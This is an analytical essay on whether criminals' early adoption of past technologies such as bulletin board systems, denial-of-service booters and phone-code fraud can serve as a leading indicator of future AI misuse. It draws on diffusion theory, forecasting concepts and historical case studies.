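# Criminal early adoption of past technologies as a leading indicator for AI misuse

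## The claim and how to test it

Police agencies, security companies and journalists often describe criminals as early adopters of technology. A stronger version of the idea is that what criminals do with a new technology shows which harms will be common once everybody has it. On that view, what criminals do with artificial intelligence now shows how people will misuse it later. Most of the recent interest is in generative AI, which produces text, code, images, sound or video on request. People usually look for evidence on illicit forums, which are online discussion sites or channels where users discuss, teach or advertise crime.

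Such a forecast would be useful because governments are slow to regulate new products. Bowers and Johnson's *Facing the Future of Crime* describes "crime harvests", in which offenders exploit a weakness in a new product or service while few rules cover it. They point to smart speakers and doorbells, which collect and transmit sensitive data. The UK government introduced security legislation for these devices in 2023, but Bowers and Johnson argue that it would ideally have come before they went on sale. They conclude that governments need foresight. Watching the first offenders is one possible way to get it.

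### Five premises

People who make the argument tend to run its steps together. Taken apart, it has five premises:

1. Offenders adopt new technologies early.
2. Their early uses foreshadow the harms that later become mainstream.
3. Those uses are visible in some place where someone can watch.
4. They are visible soon enough, and clearly enough, for somebody to act.
5. AI spreads among offenders as earlier technologies did.

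The conclusion requires all five premises to be true. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). One premise can also fail while others hold. Offenders may adopt a technology early and develop methods that matter a great deal later, but do so in private chats that no outsider reads. Or the forum may be open to anyone, but the one important post may be buried under boasts and advertisements for tools that do not work.

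The best-known advocate is Marc Goodman, who spent a decade in the Los Angeles police and then worked with Interpol. "Criminals are very much early adopters of technology," he said in Brandeis University's *Next-Generation Breaking and Entering*. The publisher of his book *Future Crimes* (2015) goes further, describing criminals as often "the earliest, and most innovative" adopters. Goodman titled one chapter "Moore's Outlaws", after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to an article in the NZ Herald, the phrase means that criminal use of a new technology also tends to grow exponentially. Goodman holds a form of the second premise too. He told Brandeis that identity theft, card fraud and cyberbullying are only "the earliest versions of the technology-related crimes we will see in the future", and he named cars, lifts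 and pacemakers among the next targets. This forecast is looser than the premise requires, because Goodman predicts that crime will move on to new targets, not that a particular early abuse will become common.

Police foresight reports make similar statements. Europol's *Crime in the age of technology* (2017) opens by asserting that criminals "quickly adopt and integrate new technologies" into their methods, and in *EU SOCTA 2025*, its assessment of serious and organised crime, the agency wrote that emerging technologies such as AI accelerate crime. The first and fifth premises appear together in a joint press release by Europol, the security company Trend Micro and the United Nations crime research institute, UNICRI (2020). In it, Martin Roesler of Trend Micro said that cybercriminals have "always been early adopters of the latest technology and AI is no ...". Europol's representative spoke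 more cautiously, of anticipating "possible malicious uses". The difference matters a little because Trend Micro sells protection against cybercriminals, and Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, warn that the security industry habitually markets through fear, uncertainty and doubt.

These statements draw on professional experience, and not all the details behind them support the claim. Later in the same 2017 paper, Europol wrote that criminal abuse of Bitcoin had grown "in parallel with its general adoption and legitimate use", and that most of the secure messaging apps criminals used were everyday brands. Criminals who choose the same apps as other people at about the same time are not early adopters. The anecdotes also need checking. According to the NZ Herald article, the first commercial use of drones was to carry drugs across borders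 and over prison walls, but in 2017 Europol was still predicting that drug traffickers "will likely invest" in them. The article ends by quoting a Canadian expert panel, which found that criminals were "generally backwards in their choices of techniques" and that the police and other state agencies were the real pioneers in communications.

Researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre also doubt the first premise. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) argue that the cybercrime underground has little capacity to innovate at the frontier and mostly adapts mature, legitimate products. They think new criminal markets will probably emerge once commercial firms have made fully automated AI agents work. If they are right, commercial adoption predicts criminal adoption rather than the reverse, and someone worried about crime should watch business software.

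### What "early" means

A claim about early adoption needs some measure of earliness. The standard one comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* first appeared in 1962 and drew on studies of matters such as how Iowa farmers took up hybrid maize. Diffusion, in the definition that Dupont and colleagues take from Rogers, is the gradual passing of a new idea or practice from person to person within a community, by whatever channels its people use. Few people adopt at first, then many in quick succession, then the last few stragglers. A graph of the running total has the shape of a stretched S. Rogers divided the adopters into five groups by when they joined:

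| Group | Share of adopters | Running total | Typical attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | 2.5% | Keen to try new things, at ease with uncertainty |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 16% | Respected by peers, selective about what they endorse |
| Early majority | 34% | 50% | Follow the early adopters and spread the word |
| Late majority | 34% | 84% | Sceptical, want evidence or feel social pressure |
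| Laggards | 16% | 100% | Attached to routine, suspicious of change |

Rogers derived these percentages by assuming that adoption times are roughly normally distributed and dividing the distribution at its mean, at one and two standard deviations before the mean, and at one standard deviation after it. The percentages are a convention, and Dupont and colleagues call them "indicative only" because every innovation spreads at its own rate.

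Every population has innovators, because if all the burglars, or all the dentists, who ever adopt a technology are ranked by adoption date, some of them must be in the first 2.5 percent. Finding one offender who used a technology in its first year therefore does not show that offenders in general adopt early. The premise requires evidence that offenders, as a group, adopted sooner than other people did.

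Secondly, the groups are shares of the people who eventually adopt, so nobody can assign them with confidence until adoption is nearly over. *Ready, set, go!*, a study of how a training programme for family caregivers spread, had 51 adopting sites to rank, and could then label the first eight as innovators and early adopters. An observer of a live technology has no such total. A common formula for the S-curve shows the difficulty:

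N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here N is the number of users at time t, K is the final number, r is the growth rate, and m is the date when half have joined. While N is far below K, the formula is very nearly K·e^(r(t − m)), which is exponential growth. Many different pairs of K and m then produce the same curve, so a tool that will reach 20,000 users and one that will reach 20 million can look identical while the count is still in the hundreds.

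Rogers also described the stages each person goes through with an innovation. They learn that it exists (knowledge), form an attitude to it (persuasion), choose to adopt or reject it (decision), put it to use (implementation), and then keep it, adapt it or give it up (confirmation). This matters for forum monitoring because much forum conversation belongs to the first two stages. A thread full of questions about a new AI tool is evidence of curiosity, but the people posting may well reject the tool after a week. Five perceived qualities of an innovation affect whether people adopt it: its advantage over what they already use, its fit with their needs and values, how difficult it is to use, how easy it is to try out, and how easily others can see the results.

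Dupont and colleagues point out that criminologists have made little use of all this. The model also has critics. The Open University summarises one complaint, that Rogers reduced adoption to a yes or no and treated the innovation as fixed while it spread. He allowed for "re-invention" by users only in later editions, and briefly. That is a real weakness when the model is applied to crime, because an offender's contribution is often the re-invention, a use that the makers never planned.

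### Leading, coincident and lagging

A leading indicator is a measure that regularly changes before the outcome people use it to predict. *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project*, from the Conference Board, a business research group, describes three composite indexes of the US economy. The leading index has historically turned before the economy as a whole, the coincident index at about the same time, and the lagging index generally afterwards. Building permits for new private housing are one of the leading index's ten components because a builder needs a permit before hiring anybody. According to the Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August*, the leading index turns around seven months before the business cycle does. Those seven months are its lead time, the interval between a usable signal and the event.

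Even this index, with decades of data behind it, is sometimes wrong. The Conference Board calls its timing irregular and "false signals" inevitable. In December 2022 the Board's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* projected a recession starting around the end of that year or early in 2023. None came, and the Board withdrew the forecast in early 2024. The investment newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes, in *misleading indicators still misleading*, scornfully accused the Board of changing the rule of thumb after the fact. It meant the popular rule that three monthly falls in a row signal a recession. The Board had earlier rejected that rule in favour of a stricter one, which required a fall of about 2.5 percent together with declines in most of the ten components. Whoever is right about the history, the dispute shows why forecasters should define in advance what counts as a signal.

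Measures of crime fall into the same three classes. Convictions and victim surveys lag, often by years. Calls to a bank's fraud desk rise at about the time of the fraud. Talk and trade on illicit forums may lead, but this needs to be tested, and the parallel growth that Europol described for Bitcoin fits a coincident indicator. Forum talk can also trail public use. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the forum Dread, dates the first mentions of AI in two late stages of fraud to 18 and 27 months after the release of ChatGPT.

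The "regularly" in the definition is hard to establish. Early crimes that later became common are easy to find, but showing a regular connection also requires counting the false alarms (signals that no corresponding harm followed) and the misses (harms that no signal preceded), and knowing the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs among all the cases considered. Suppose that 20 technologies attracted criminals early and 5 of them went on to cause widespread harm, and that another 20 attracted no early criminals and 5 of those also caused widespread harm. Harm then occurs at the base rate of one in four with or without the signal, so early criminal use does not help predict it, even though five cases appear to show that it does. The NZ Herald's story of robbers who used the game Pokémon Go to draw players into dark alleys may be a false alarm, because it is hard to name a mainstream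 harm that it foretold.

### Five dates and one interval

Claims that criminals were "first" or "ahead" usually omit the date of whatever they were ahead of. Recording the same five dates for each technology makes the technologies comparable.

| Date | What marks it |
|---|---|
| Public availability | Anyone who wants the technology can download it, buy it or sign up for it |
| First documented criminal use | The earliest crime using the technology that a court record, study or reliable report attests |
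| Routine criminal use | A market, service or repeated method exists that ordinary offenders can use |
| Mass public use | Surveys or user counts show that use has spread from enthusiasts to a large part of the public |
| Mainstream harm | Harm reaches many people outside the early user group and appears in official or survey statistics |

The dates may not fall in this order, and some technologies never reach all five. Mainstream harm can arrive without mass public use because victims don't have to use the technology themselves. For example, someone who has never used voice cloning can lose money to a scammer who does.

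An adoption lag is the time between two of these dates. The lag from public availability to first documented criminal use is the longest the first offender can have taken, since earlier crimes may have gone unrecorded. On its own, this lag is weak evidence about the first premise, because somebody is always first. Comparing the dates of routine criminal use and mass public use is a better test, because it compares ordinary offenders with ordinary people.

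The warning period runs from when somebody could have recognised the signal to when mainstream harm occurs. Counting from the first documented criminal use would overstate it, for two reasons. First, the crime may become known only long after it happened, when a case reaches court or a researcher finds an old post, and a warning cannot start before anyone knows of it. Second, a single crime is weak evidence of a trend. Routine criminal use, such as a service on sale or a method that many people copy, is a later but more believable signal.

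A hypothetical timeline shows how the length of the warning depends on which event counts as the signal. A company releases a tool in month 0. An offender first uses it for a crime in month 10, and a court case reveals the crime in month 22. By month 30 the method is in routine use, with sellers offering it as a service, and by month 60 the harm is widespread enough to register in national statistics. That is 50 months after the first crime, 38 months after the court case and 30 months after the method became routine. If a new law takes 24 months to pass and enforce, a government that acts on the single court case has 14 months to spare, while one that waits for the service to appear has 6. Whether a signal comes soon enough also depends on who receives it, because a bank or software company that can change its systems in a few weeks has far more time to spare.

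### Shares and numbers

Writers easily confuse the claim that criminals took up a technology sooner than other people did with the claim that most of its early users were criminals. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

A hypothetical technology has 10,000 users in its first years, and 4,000 of them use it for crime. Some years later it has 100 million users, and 500,000 of them use it for crime. The illicit share has fallen 80-fold, from 40 percent to 0.5 percent, but the number of illicit users has risen 125-fold because the total number of users has grown 10,000-fold. A defender of the technology who cites the share to say crime has fallen and a police chief who cites the number to say it has risen would both be telling the truth.

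The population in this example, also invented, is 2 million offenders and 200 million other people. In the early period, 4,000 offenders, or 0.2 percent, use the technology for crime. The 6,000 lawful users are 0.003 percent of everyone else. Offenders are therefore about 67 times as likely to be users, which makes them early adopters in the sense the first premise requires. Yet most early users are law-abiding, and 99.8 percent of offenders do not use the technology. In the later period the comparison reverses, with a quarter of offenders using the technology for crime and about half of everyone else using it lawfully.

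For forecasting harm, the number of offenders matters more than their share of users, but even the number is only a proxy. If the first 4,000 offenders each cheat ten people a year and the later 500,000 each cheat only one, the number of victims rises from 40,000 to 500,000. That is a 12.5-fold increase, while the number of offenders grows 125-fold. Better tools could as easily increase the number of victims per offender. A published percentage of illicit use, with neither a total nor an estimate of victims, doesn't show whether each offender is harming more people or fewer.

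## Why some offenders adopt early and most do not

Most offenders, like most people, have little reason to try an untested tool while their current one works. Some have strong reasons to try it anyway, and the premise that offenders adopt early depends on how many have such reasons.

### Reasons to go first

A new technology may be worth far more to an offender than to anyone else. Encryption gives someone messaging a friend a little privacy, but it may spare a drug trafficker years in prison. Being able to contact a million strangers is also useful to a fraudster, who needs only a handful of them to reply, but not to most plumbers, who can't serve customers on another continent.

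Offenders can also start using a new system sooner because they skip the checks that slow lawful adopters, such as the regulators and auditors a bank has to satisfy. Sometimes the law is unprepared too. The criminologist McQuade, in *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security*, writes that US prosecutors struggled with the case of Robert Morris, who released the first internet worm in 1988, because the computer crime statute was so new.

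The first offenders to succeed with a new method can make a lot of money because nobody has built a defence yet. Collier and Clayton (2022) write in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that when researchers publish an easily exploited flaw in widely used software, attackers may break into very large numbers of systems within hours. Their examples are Heartbleed (2014), which exposed the contents of servers' memory, and Log4Shell (2021), which let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

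Finally, ordinary companies turn criminal businesses away, which gives those businesses a reason to take an interest in payment systems that cannot shut them out. "Booters", for example, are websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it drops offline. One booter operator told Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, that his group took payments through PayPal accounts opened under random email addresses. They attached supermarket gift cards to the accounts and wrote a script that sent each payment to an account with room for it.

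### McQuade's theory

McQuade fits such incentives into a general theory in which criminals and police compete in something like an arms race. Each side adapts to the other's gains, and the police are more likely to catch offenders who fall behind. Offenders use technology for ten main purposes, including communication, concealment, surveillance and storing value. A radically new use for any of these produces what he calls a new crime. These crimes are rare and may break no existing law. They are also complex, in the sense that investigators who have seen one cannot yet explain to other investigators how it works.

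Copycats then turn the new crime into an adaptive crime, a technical variation on a known offence that courts can mostly handle under existing law. Once statutes, case law and police statistics cover it, it has become an ordinary crime. McQuade calls the whole rise and fall a technology crime wave, and he proposes a formula for its size:

M = (C × I × D) / (R × U)

C is the complexity of the crime. I is its intensity, meaning deaths, injuries, losses and public outrage. D is its diffusion, the number of incidents across jurisdictions in a given period. R and U are how well the authorities recognise and understand the crime, and the wave shrinks as their recognition and understanding improve.

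McQuade's formula is a sketch with no units or worked values, and he says the theory still needs data. He suggests estimating outrage partly from media coverage and checking the results against media accounts, which would make the test partly circular. One of his examples is also wrong. He writes that no law against hijacking existed when the man known as D. B. Cooper seized an airliner in 1971 and parachuted out of it, but Congress had made aircraft piracy a federal crime in 1961. Famous cases are often not the first, so dating a wave from them puts its start too late.

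Even if the theory is right, it gives only limited support to the premise of early adoption. McQuade thinks that successful criminals "are disinclined to change either their preferred tools or techniques", which implies that a few innovate and most carry on as before. He also treats it as obvious that new crimes become ordinary ones, so he makes no allowance for false alarms. "Ordinary" here means familiar to the courts, and an offence can become familiar to them without ever harming many people.

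### Run-of-the-mill crime

In April 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire copied a gift-voucher website, bought Google adverts that placed his copy above the real site, and made £6,000 in a week. When the police arrested him, they found 12,000 credit card numbers and 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000. The police and the judge both called the fraud sophisticated. Collier and Clayton begin with this case because they think it was ordinary. Copying a website is easy, buying adverts is normal business, and criminals routinely open many accounts. Their other examples include TalkTalk, a British internet provider, which said in 2015 that its attackers were very smart. The attackers were teenagers, and the method they used had existed since before they were born.

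Collier and Clayton attribute exaggerated claims of criminal sophistication to incentives. A company that has lost its customers' data wants the attack to look unstoppable, the police want their cases to look difficult, security firms have products to sell, and offenders like to be thought skilled. Press statements and court remarks are therefore poor evidence that criminals are using anything new. Between 2005 and 2013, the share of frauds that US courts assessed as sophisticated rose from 2.9 to 11.7 percent. The legal scholarship that Collier and Clayton cite attributes the rise to courts requiring less for a fraud to count as sophisticated. A researcher who relied on those rulings could therefore mistake a change in legal standards for criminal innovation.

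Collier and Clayton's account of who does what in cybercrime is more damaging to the premise. Academics, security professionals and states discover most new types of attack, and most of these never become common in real crime. One example is Rowhammer, which corrupts data in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. Skilled intruders mostly work from a list of known exploits. Tool builders package old techniques, and their phishing kits (ready-made fake login pages) have barely changed in 15 years. Most of the direct, serious harm comes from people Collier and Clayton call entrepreneurs, who buy the tools and build a scam or business around them. Entrepreneurs generally move into a type of crime after better tools and services have reduced the skill it requires.

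Adoption can spread suddenly because one capable person can remove the skill barrier for everyone else. This happened when someone posted the source code of Mirai, malware that takes over poorly secured internet devices, on HackForums. The victims' skills matter too. Many extortion victims could not work out how to pay in Bitcoin, so some gangs ran customer support for them.

Collier and Clayton's paper draws on earlier research and long experience rather than new data, so it explains why most offenders would lag but doesn't estimate how many do. It dates from June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and its account of how much skill a crime needs may be out of date.

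Collier and colleagues held eleven interviews with people who ran or maintained booters, whom they recruited through posts on the booters' websites and chat channels. They then searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from 25 forums and chat sites for discussion of similar work. When asked how they spent their time, most interviewees described chores such as renting servers, moving to another host when one threw them out, and dealing with customers. Forum moderators often earned around $20 a month. One person wrote in a chat channel about running a botnet, a network of infected computers under one person's control: "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it." Few of these workers understood their systems in any depth. They passed on rules of thumb and worked by trial and error.

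A business like this has good reason to avoid experiments, because customers leave quickly when the service goes down. But the researchers studied volunteers and public forums, and chose their cases because each was a support service, so the findings may not hold for ransomware crews or fraud gangs. They also did not compare when offenders and other people took up any technology. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the researchers' summary on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes burnout as a much more common way out of cybercrime than arrest. That may be right, but eleven interviews cannot establish a rate.

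### From first attempt to volume crime

Somebody still has to start these services. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as founders of small technology companies and examines what lets such a company start and grow. Its framework has six stages: preconditions, barriers to entry, pathways to scale, bottlenecks, weak defenders and saturation. The history of rented denial-of-service attacks traced by Collier and colleagues fits this framework fairly well.

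Attackers need a supply of machines that will send traffic to a target. They can infect computers to build a botnet, or they can use reflection, which requires no infection. In reflection, the attacker sends a small request to a misconfigured server and forges the victim's address as the return address, so the server sends a much larger reply to the victim. There was also demand for attacks, because online gaming had long had a minority who enjoyed cheating and tormenting other players.

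Denial-of-service attacks were hard to carry out at first. Protesters linked to Anonymous, a loose activist movement, relied on many volunteers around the world, who pointed their own computers at one website. Splinter groups later used botnets, which took skill, for harassment or amusement. The attacks became widespread when sellers set up websites where a customer with no skill could pay and type in an address. In 2019 the UK Labour Party described "large-scale and sophisticated attacks" after one of its websites was targeted, but according to Collier and Clayton, anyone could have bought that kind of attack for a few pounds.

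The main bottleneck for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, is staff. The largest run dozens of servers, and few competent people will tolerate the work of maintaining them. A service can lose its reputation soon after its administrator quits. Many smaller operators resell capacity from bigger ones instead, and one said that 70 percent of his attack power came from other sites.

Defenders are weak partly because the misconfigured servers belong to people who are not the victims and have little reason to fix them. Booter customers also believe, generally correctly, that the police will not bother with them. Even so, Britain's National Crime Agency has had some success with adverts aimed at the least skilled offenders. Saturation is harder to document, but the supply of vulnerable machines is finite, and Hughes and colleagues expect that further automation would make booters compete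 harder for machines and customers.

With hindsight, an analyst could fit almost any successful crime into the framework's six stages. Testing it as a forecasting tool would require people to rate new crimes before knowing the outcome, and Anderson and colleagues claim only that it "may help predict" which ones succeed. The history of booters also shows that the first users can be a poor guide to later ones. The first users were political protesters, but much of the later market came from gamers who wanted to disconnect an opponent.

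### Why most offenders wait

Anderson and colleagues wrote on Light Blue Touchpaper that criminal start-ups run "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall", because a malware gang cannot raise venture capital and has to pay for new ideas from its own income. Hughes and colleagues add that no institution protects new criminal ventures from predatory rivals, and that many experiments fail before they grow.

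In an invented example, a fraudster earns £1,000 a month from an established scam. A new tool costs £300 and has a one-in-five chance of working, in which case it brings in £3,000 a month. Dropping the scam to try the tool for a month has an expected return of £300 (a fifth of £3,000, minus the £300 price), which is £700 less than the scam earns. Each further month that a working tool lasts adds £400 to the expected gain, a fifth of the extra £2,000 it earns over the scam. The trial therefore pays only if a working tool would last at least three months before defenders block it. A fraudster whose scam the police have just shut down gives up no income by trying the tool, so the expected gain is £300 even if a working tool would last only one month.

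Criminals face obstacles to adopting new technology that lawful adopters rarely face. Dupont and colleagues call these obstacles "change retardants" and argue that Rogers's model of diffusion should include them. Researchers developed that model largely to help useful innovations spread, in fields such as farming and public health, whereas criminal innovations spread while other people are trying to stop them.

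Distrust of sellers discourages offenders from adopting new tools. A buyer cannot sue the seller, and the tool may contain a back door that sends the stolen data to whoever wrote it. Offenders also fear the police, since an unfamiliar service could be a trap and their security habits may not suit it. Fraud weakens the market too. If most of the new tools on a forum are fakes, sensible buyers will offer little for any of them, so people with real tools have less reason to sell there. Rumours and contradictory reports make it even harder to decide whether to adopt a tool. Offenders who succeed with a new method have reason to keep quiet, while arrests make the news, so their peers probably hear more about failures than successes.

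Dupont and colleagues proposed these as variables for future research and did not measure how long any of them delays adoption. They also suggested that the police exploit them by flooding markets with fake products and planting stories of failure. That would make the forums a less reliable guide to what offenders use, whether or not it reduced crime.

Cybercrime has become an industry despite distrust among offenders. Lusthaus (2025) cites DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind the 2021 ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and the software company Kaseya, as examples of successful large-scale cooperation. Forums help offenders trust each other by providing reputation scores and escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has received the goods.

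### Predictions for the cases

If these arguments are right, early adoption by ordinary offenders should be the exception. It should be most likely under five conditions:

1. The technology meets a need that offenders feel much more strongly than the public does, such as secrecy or a payment that no company can block.
2. Arrests, closures or better security have spoiled the method they used before.
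3. A supplier has done the difficult part for everyone else. Routine criminal use should then follow the release of a kit, a service or source code, however old the underlying technology is.
4. Victims and customers can play their part. A crime that requires them to use the technology cannot grow much until they are able to.
5. Newcomers can try it cheaply and have some way of telling a working product from a fake.

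Offenders have an unusually strong need for secrecy or for payments that nobody can block, so they should adopt Tor and cryptocurrency early, though crimes that require victims to buy or install something should grow more slowly. Criminals should adopt specially built encrypted phones before the general public does, but not free messaging apps, which everybody wants. Bulletin boards took some skill to use, so the offenders on them should be a small circle of capable hobbyists with few followers. Deepfakes require nothing of the victim but were hard to make at first, so their criminal use should increase after somebody packages them as an app or service.

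The researchers knew much of this history when they formed their theories, so a good fit between the theories and these cases is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. A bad fit would be more informative, and the clearest example would be ordinary offenders taking up a difficult, general-purpose technology before the public did, with no supplier to make it easy for them.

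## Bulletin board systems, 1978 to the mid-1990s

A bulletin board system was a computer that people dialled into over the telephone to read messages, leave replies and copy programs. Callers connected through a modem, which turns a computer's signals into tones and back again. The owner, known as the system operator or sysop, often ran the board at home as a hobby. Two Chicago hobbyists, Ward Christensen and Randy Suess, opened the first public board in February 1978. Anyone who already had a computer could set one up for as little as $350, according to testimony at an October 1985 hearing, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Pornography and Child Exploitation Prevention Act*.

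Nobody knew how many boards there were. A 1984 guide estimated that over 1,500 were active in the United States. *Legal Analysis of Electronic Bulletin Board Activities* (Soma, Smith and Sprague, 1985) put the total at 3,500 to 4,500. Soma, Smith and Sprague noted that the guide listed only 15 boards in the Denver area, where they knew of 50 or 60. Many boards were private, and callers generally had to know the sysop to get the phone number. Someone who monitored only the Denver boards in the guide would have missed at least 70 percent of them, probably including those whose operators had the most to hide.

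### Phone codes, card numbers and software

"Phreakers", who played with the phone system and made free calls, had been active since at least the late 1960s, before the boards existed. One of their first tools was the blue box, which imitated the tones that controlled long-distance lines. Competition in long-distance service then gave them an easier method. Customers of new companies such as MCI and Sprint dialled a local number and entered a personal code, usually five digits long. That allowed only 100,000 codes, so if a company had issued 10,000 of them, one guess in ten would work, and a home computer could guess all night.

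Boards let callers share what they discovered with everyone else who called. Soma and colleagues describe sections of boards that carried working codes, diagrams for blue boxes and advice on which companies could trace a call quickly. Bruce Sterling's history *The Hacker Crackdown* (1992) traces such boards back to 8BBS, which opened in California in 1980. The first well-known police action came in May 1984, when Los Angeles police seized board operator Tom Tcimpidis's computer because a caller had posted a stolen calling-card number on his board. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

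Trade in financial data had also begun by 1984. That June, the credit bureau TRW acknowledged that a password to its files had appeared on a board. Later that year, hackers who disliked a *Newsweek* reporter's articles about them posted his credit card numbers. George Minot, an executive at the online service CompuServe, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in October 1985 that people "often" published stolen access codes and card numbers on boards. He gave no figures, and his industry was lobbying for a broad computer crime law.

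The start of criminal software piracy on the boards is harder to date, because much of the early copying was not a federal crime. Hobbyists were swapping copied games by the early 1980s, but until 1997 US criminal copyright law applied only to people who copied for gain. In 1994 a judge dismissed a fraud charge against David LaMacchia, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose board had given away commercial programs.

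### The Liberty Net

In 1984 Louis Beam, a former Ku Klux Klan leader in Texas, launched the Aryan Nations Liberty Net, a group of boards in different states. He was by then a prominent figure in Aryan Nations, a white supremacist organisation in Idaho. The network carried propaganda and the names and addresses of "enemies". Canadians could also dial in, which bypassed the customs officers who could seize printed hate literature. George Dietz, a far-right publisher in West Virginia, started a board at about the same time, so Beam's may not have been the first of its kind.

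The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism, described both men's boards in *Computerized Networks of Hate* in January 1985. It reported that the organisers hoped to attract young people, stir up hatred of their enemies, make money and get round foreign bans. The warning came within about a year of the launch, partly because the boards had to admit strangers in order to recruit them. The warning did not stop the organisers. In 1988 a jury in Arkansas acquitted Beam of seditious conspiracy, and in 1995 Don Black, another former Klan leader, put Stormfront on the web. Stormfront had begun as a dial-up board and became one of the best-known white supremacist forums.

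The League described extremists' use of the web fairly well ten years in advance. But its report could not show how much the boards mattered at the time, because there was no reliable count of their users. Much of what the boards carried was also legal speech in the United States.

### What the Senate heard in 1985

Senator Paul Trible of Virginia proposed a ban on using computers to send obscene material or to arrange the sexual abuse of children. His proposal was the subject of two hearings. The first is printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Use of Computers to Transmit Material That Incites Crime* (1985). The Subcommittee on Security and Terrorism held it in June, five months after the League's report, but it was about child exploitation, and none of the four witnesses specialized in extremist groups.

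Witnesses disagreed about how much offenders were already using computers. Trible said the computer seemed to have become a "preferred means of communication" among child molesters. The Justice Department, which was willing to help with a new law, wrote that it was "unaware of any indication" that anyone was using computers to transmit obscene material or abuse images. Kenneth Lanning, an FBI specialist, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he knew of offenders who had communicated by computer, and thought bulletin boards might be their most significant use of computers. He said he did not know how many people were involved.

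Several of the cases that senators cited involved no networks, only offenders who kept records of their crimes on a computer, as others did on paper. Robert Humphreys, a Virginia prosecutor, compared one man's machine to "an electronic filing cabinet". Humphreys wrote in a June letter that the man had contacts in seven foreign countries, but in October he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it was two. The man had encrypted his mailing list, and two federal agencies and a hacker recruited by the police could not read it.

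In October, Henry Hudson, another Virginia prosecutor, said investigators had found five systems in the Washington area with information about children, and he estimated that about 500 children had been victims. He could not give details because some cases were still open. Barry Lynn of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that, beyond a few anecdotes, there was a "dearth of evidence" that offenders preferred computers.

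The best direct evidence came from Paul Hartman, a postal inspector who had gone online undercover. He answered a notice on a board, and the person who had posted it offered him illegal photographs, which arrived by mail. So in 1985 offenders used boards to find each other but still sent the images by mail, partly because modems were slow. At 1,200 bits per second, a common speed at the time, a 100-kilobyte picture took about 14 minutes to send. The 14,400-bit-per-second modems of the early 1990s cut that to a little over one minute. In 1993 the US Customs Service raided Americans who had been downloading abuse images from a board in Denmark.

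The hearings were more accurate as forecasts than as descriptions. Senator Mitch McConnell said in June that computer transmission of such material was "potentially far more pervasive" than the exchange of instant photographs, and he was right. The CyberTipline, the US centre for reports of online child exploitation, opened in 1998 and received more than a million reports in 2014. That figure counts reports rather than victims, and many reports concern copies of the same images, but no plausible correction would reverse the conclusion.

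Minot predicted that the potential for computer abuse "of all kinds" would grow exponentially as computers spread to homes and offices. He was right about the direction, but his forecast of abuse had no date or quantity, which made it hard to prove wrong. His one precise figure, a research firm's projection of 4.2 million subscribers to online services by 1988, was too high. William Webster, the director of the FBI, was more careful. Asked whether computer "sex talk" services would spread as fast as telephone ones had, he said the need to own a computer would hold them back. In 1984 only about 8 percent of US households had one, according to the Census Bureau. Webster had identified the constraint, and online pornography did spread once computer ownership was no longer a barrier.

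The sceptics had a good case in 1985, because there was little evidence of a large existing problem. McConnell's forecast followed instead from what the technology could do and what offenders already did with cameras and the post. He would have learned little more by counting cases on the boards, because there were so few.

The warning also came early enough for Congress to act. In 1988, several years before most Americans had heard of the web, it explicitly banned using computers to transport or distribute child abuse images. The law gave prosecutors a clear offence to charge, but the trade still grew enormously. Early warning and a timely law were not enough without the means to find offenders and remove the material.

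### Informants and sting boards

Humphreys said in October that his police department, in the largest city in Virginia, lacked the expertise even to detect these crimes. That left room for amateurs, the best known of whom was John Maxfield, a telephone technician near Detroit who used the name Cable Pair. He joined hacker boards in the early 1980s, passed information to the FBI, and set up a business, BoardScan, that sold companies intelligence about hackers. Hackers blamed him for the FBI's raids of October 1983 on a group called the Inner Circle, whose members had broken into a commercial email system. In 1986 he and a Detroit television reporter ran a board as a trap. Several police forces also ran sting boards.

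This work identified offenders and closed some boards, but there is little sign that it reduced phone fraud overall. Much of what an informant saw was teenage boasting, and suspicious users could return under a new name or move to a board that Maxfield had not found. He also made his living from companies' fear of hackers, so his accounts of the danger should be read with some caution. In May 1990, after a decade of such monitoring, the Secret Service was still carrying out mass raids over stolen phone codes and card numbers. Operation Sundevil involved 27 search warrants and yielded about 23,000 floppy disks but only a handful of arrests.

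Hartman's work was more productive because it was narrower. He was looking for people who would commit a specific crime, and the photographs they sent him were evidence. Even so, he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the openness he found online "far exceeded" what he had expected. Any investigator who subscribed to ordinary commercial services could have seen child exploitation there before Hartman's agency knew to look for it.

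### What outlived the boards

The theft of long-distance calls was probably the most common crime on the boards, but unlike the others, it faded. Telephone companies lengthened their codes and let customers choose a long-distance company in advance and dial directly, so calls from home no longer needed a code. Exchanges moved their control signals to a separate channel that callers could not reach, so blue boxes stopped working. Calls also became so cheap that few people bothered to steal them. Telephone fraud survives, chiefly against companies' switchboards, but an analyst in 1985 who ranked future harms by how much the boards discussed them would have been wrong to put it first.

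Card fraud lasted because stolen card numbers became more useful. Once shops had moved online, a card number could buy almost anything, whereas a stolen phone code was good only for calls. By the early 2000s, web forums such as Shadowcrew were selling card numbers to thousands of members. Abuse imagery and extremist organising lasted because they depend on scattered people finding each other and exchanging material in secret, which every later network has made easier.

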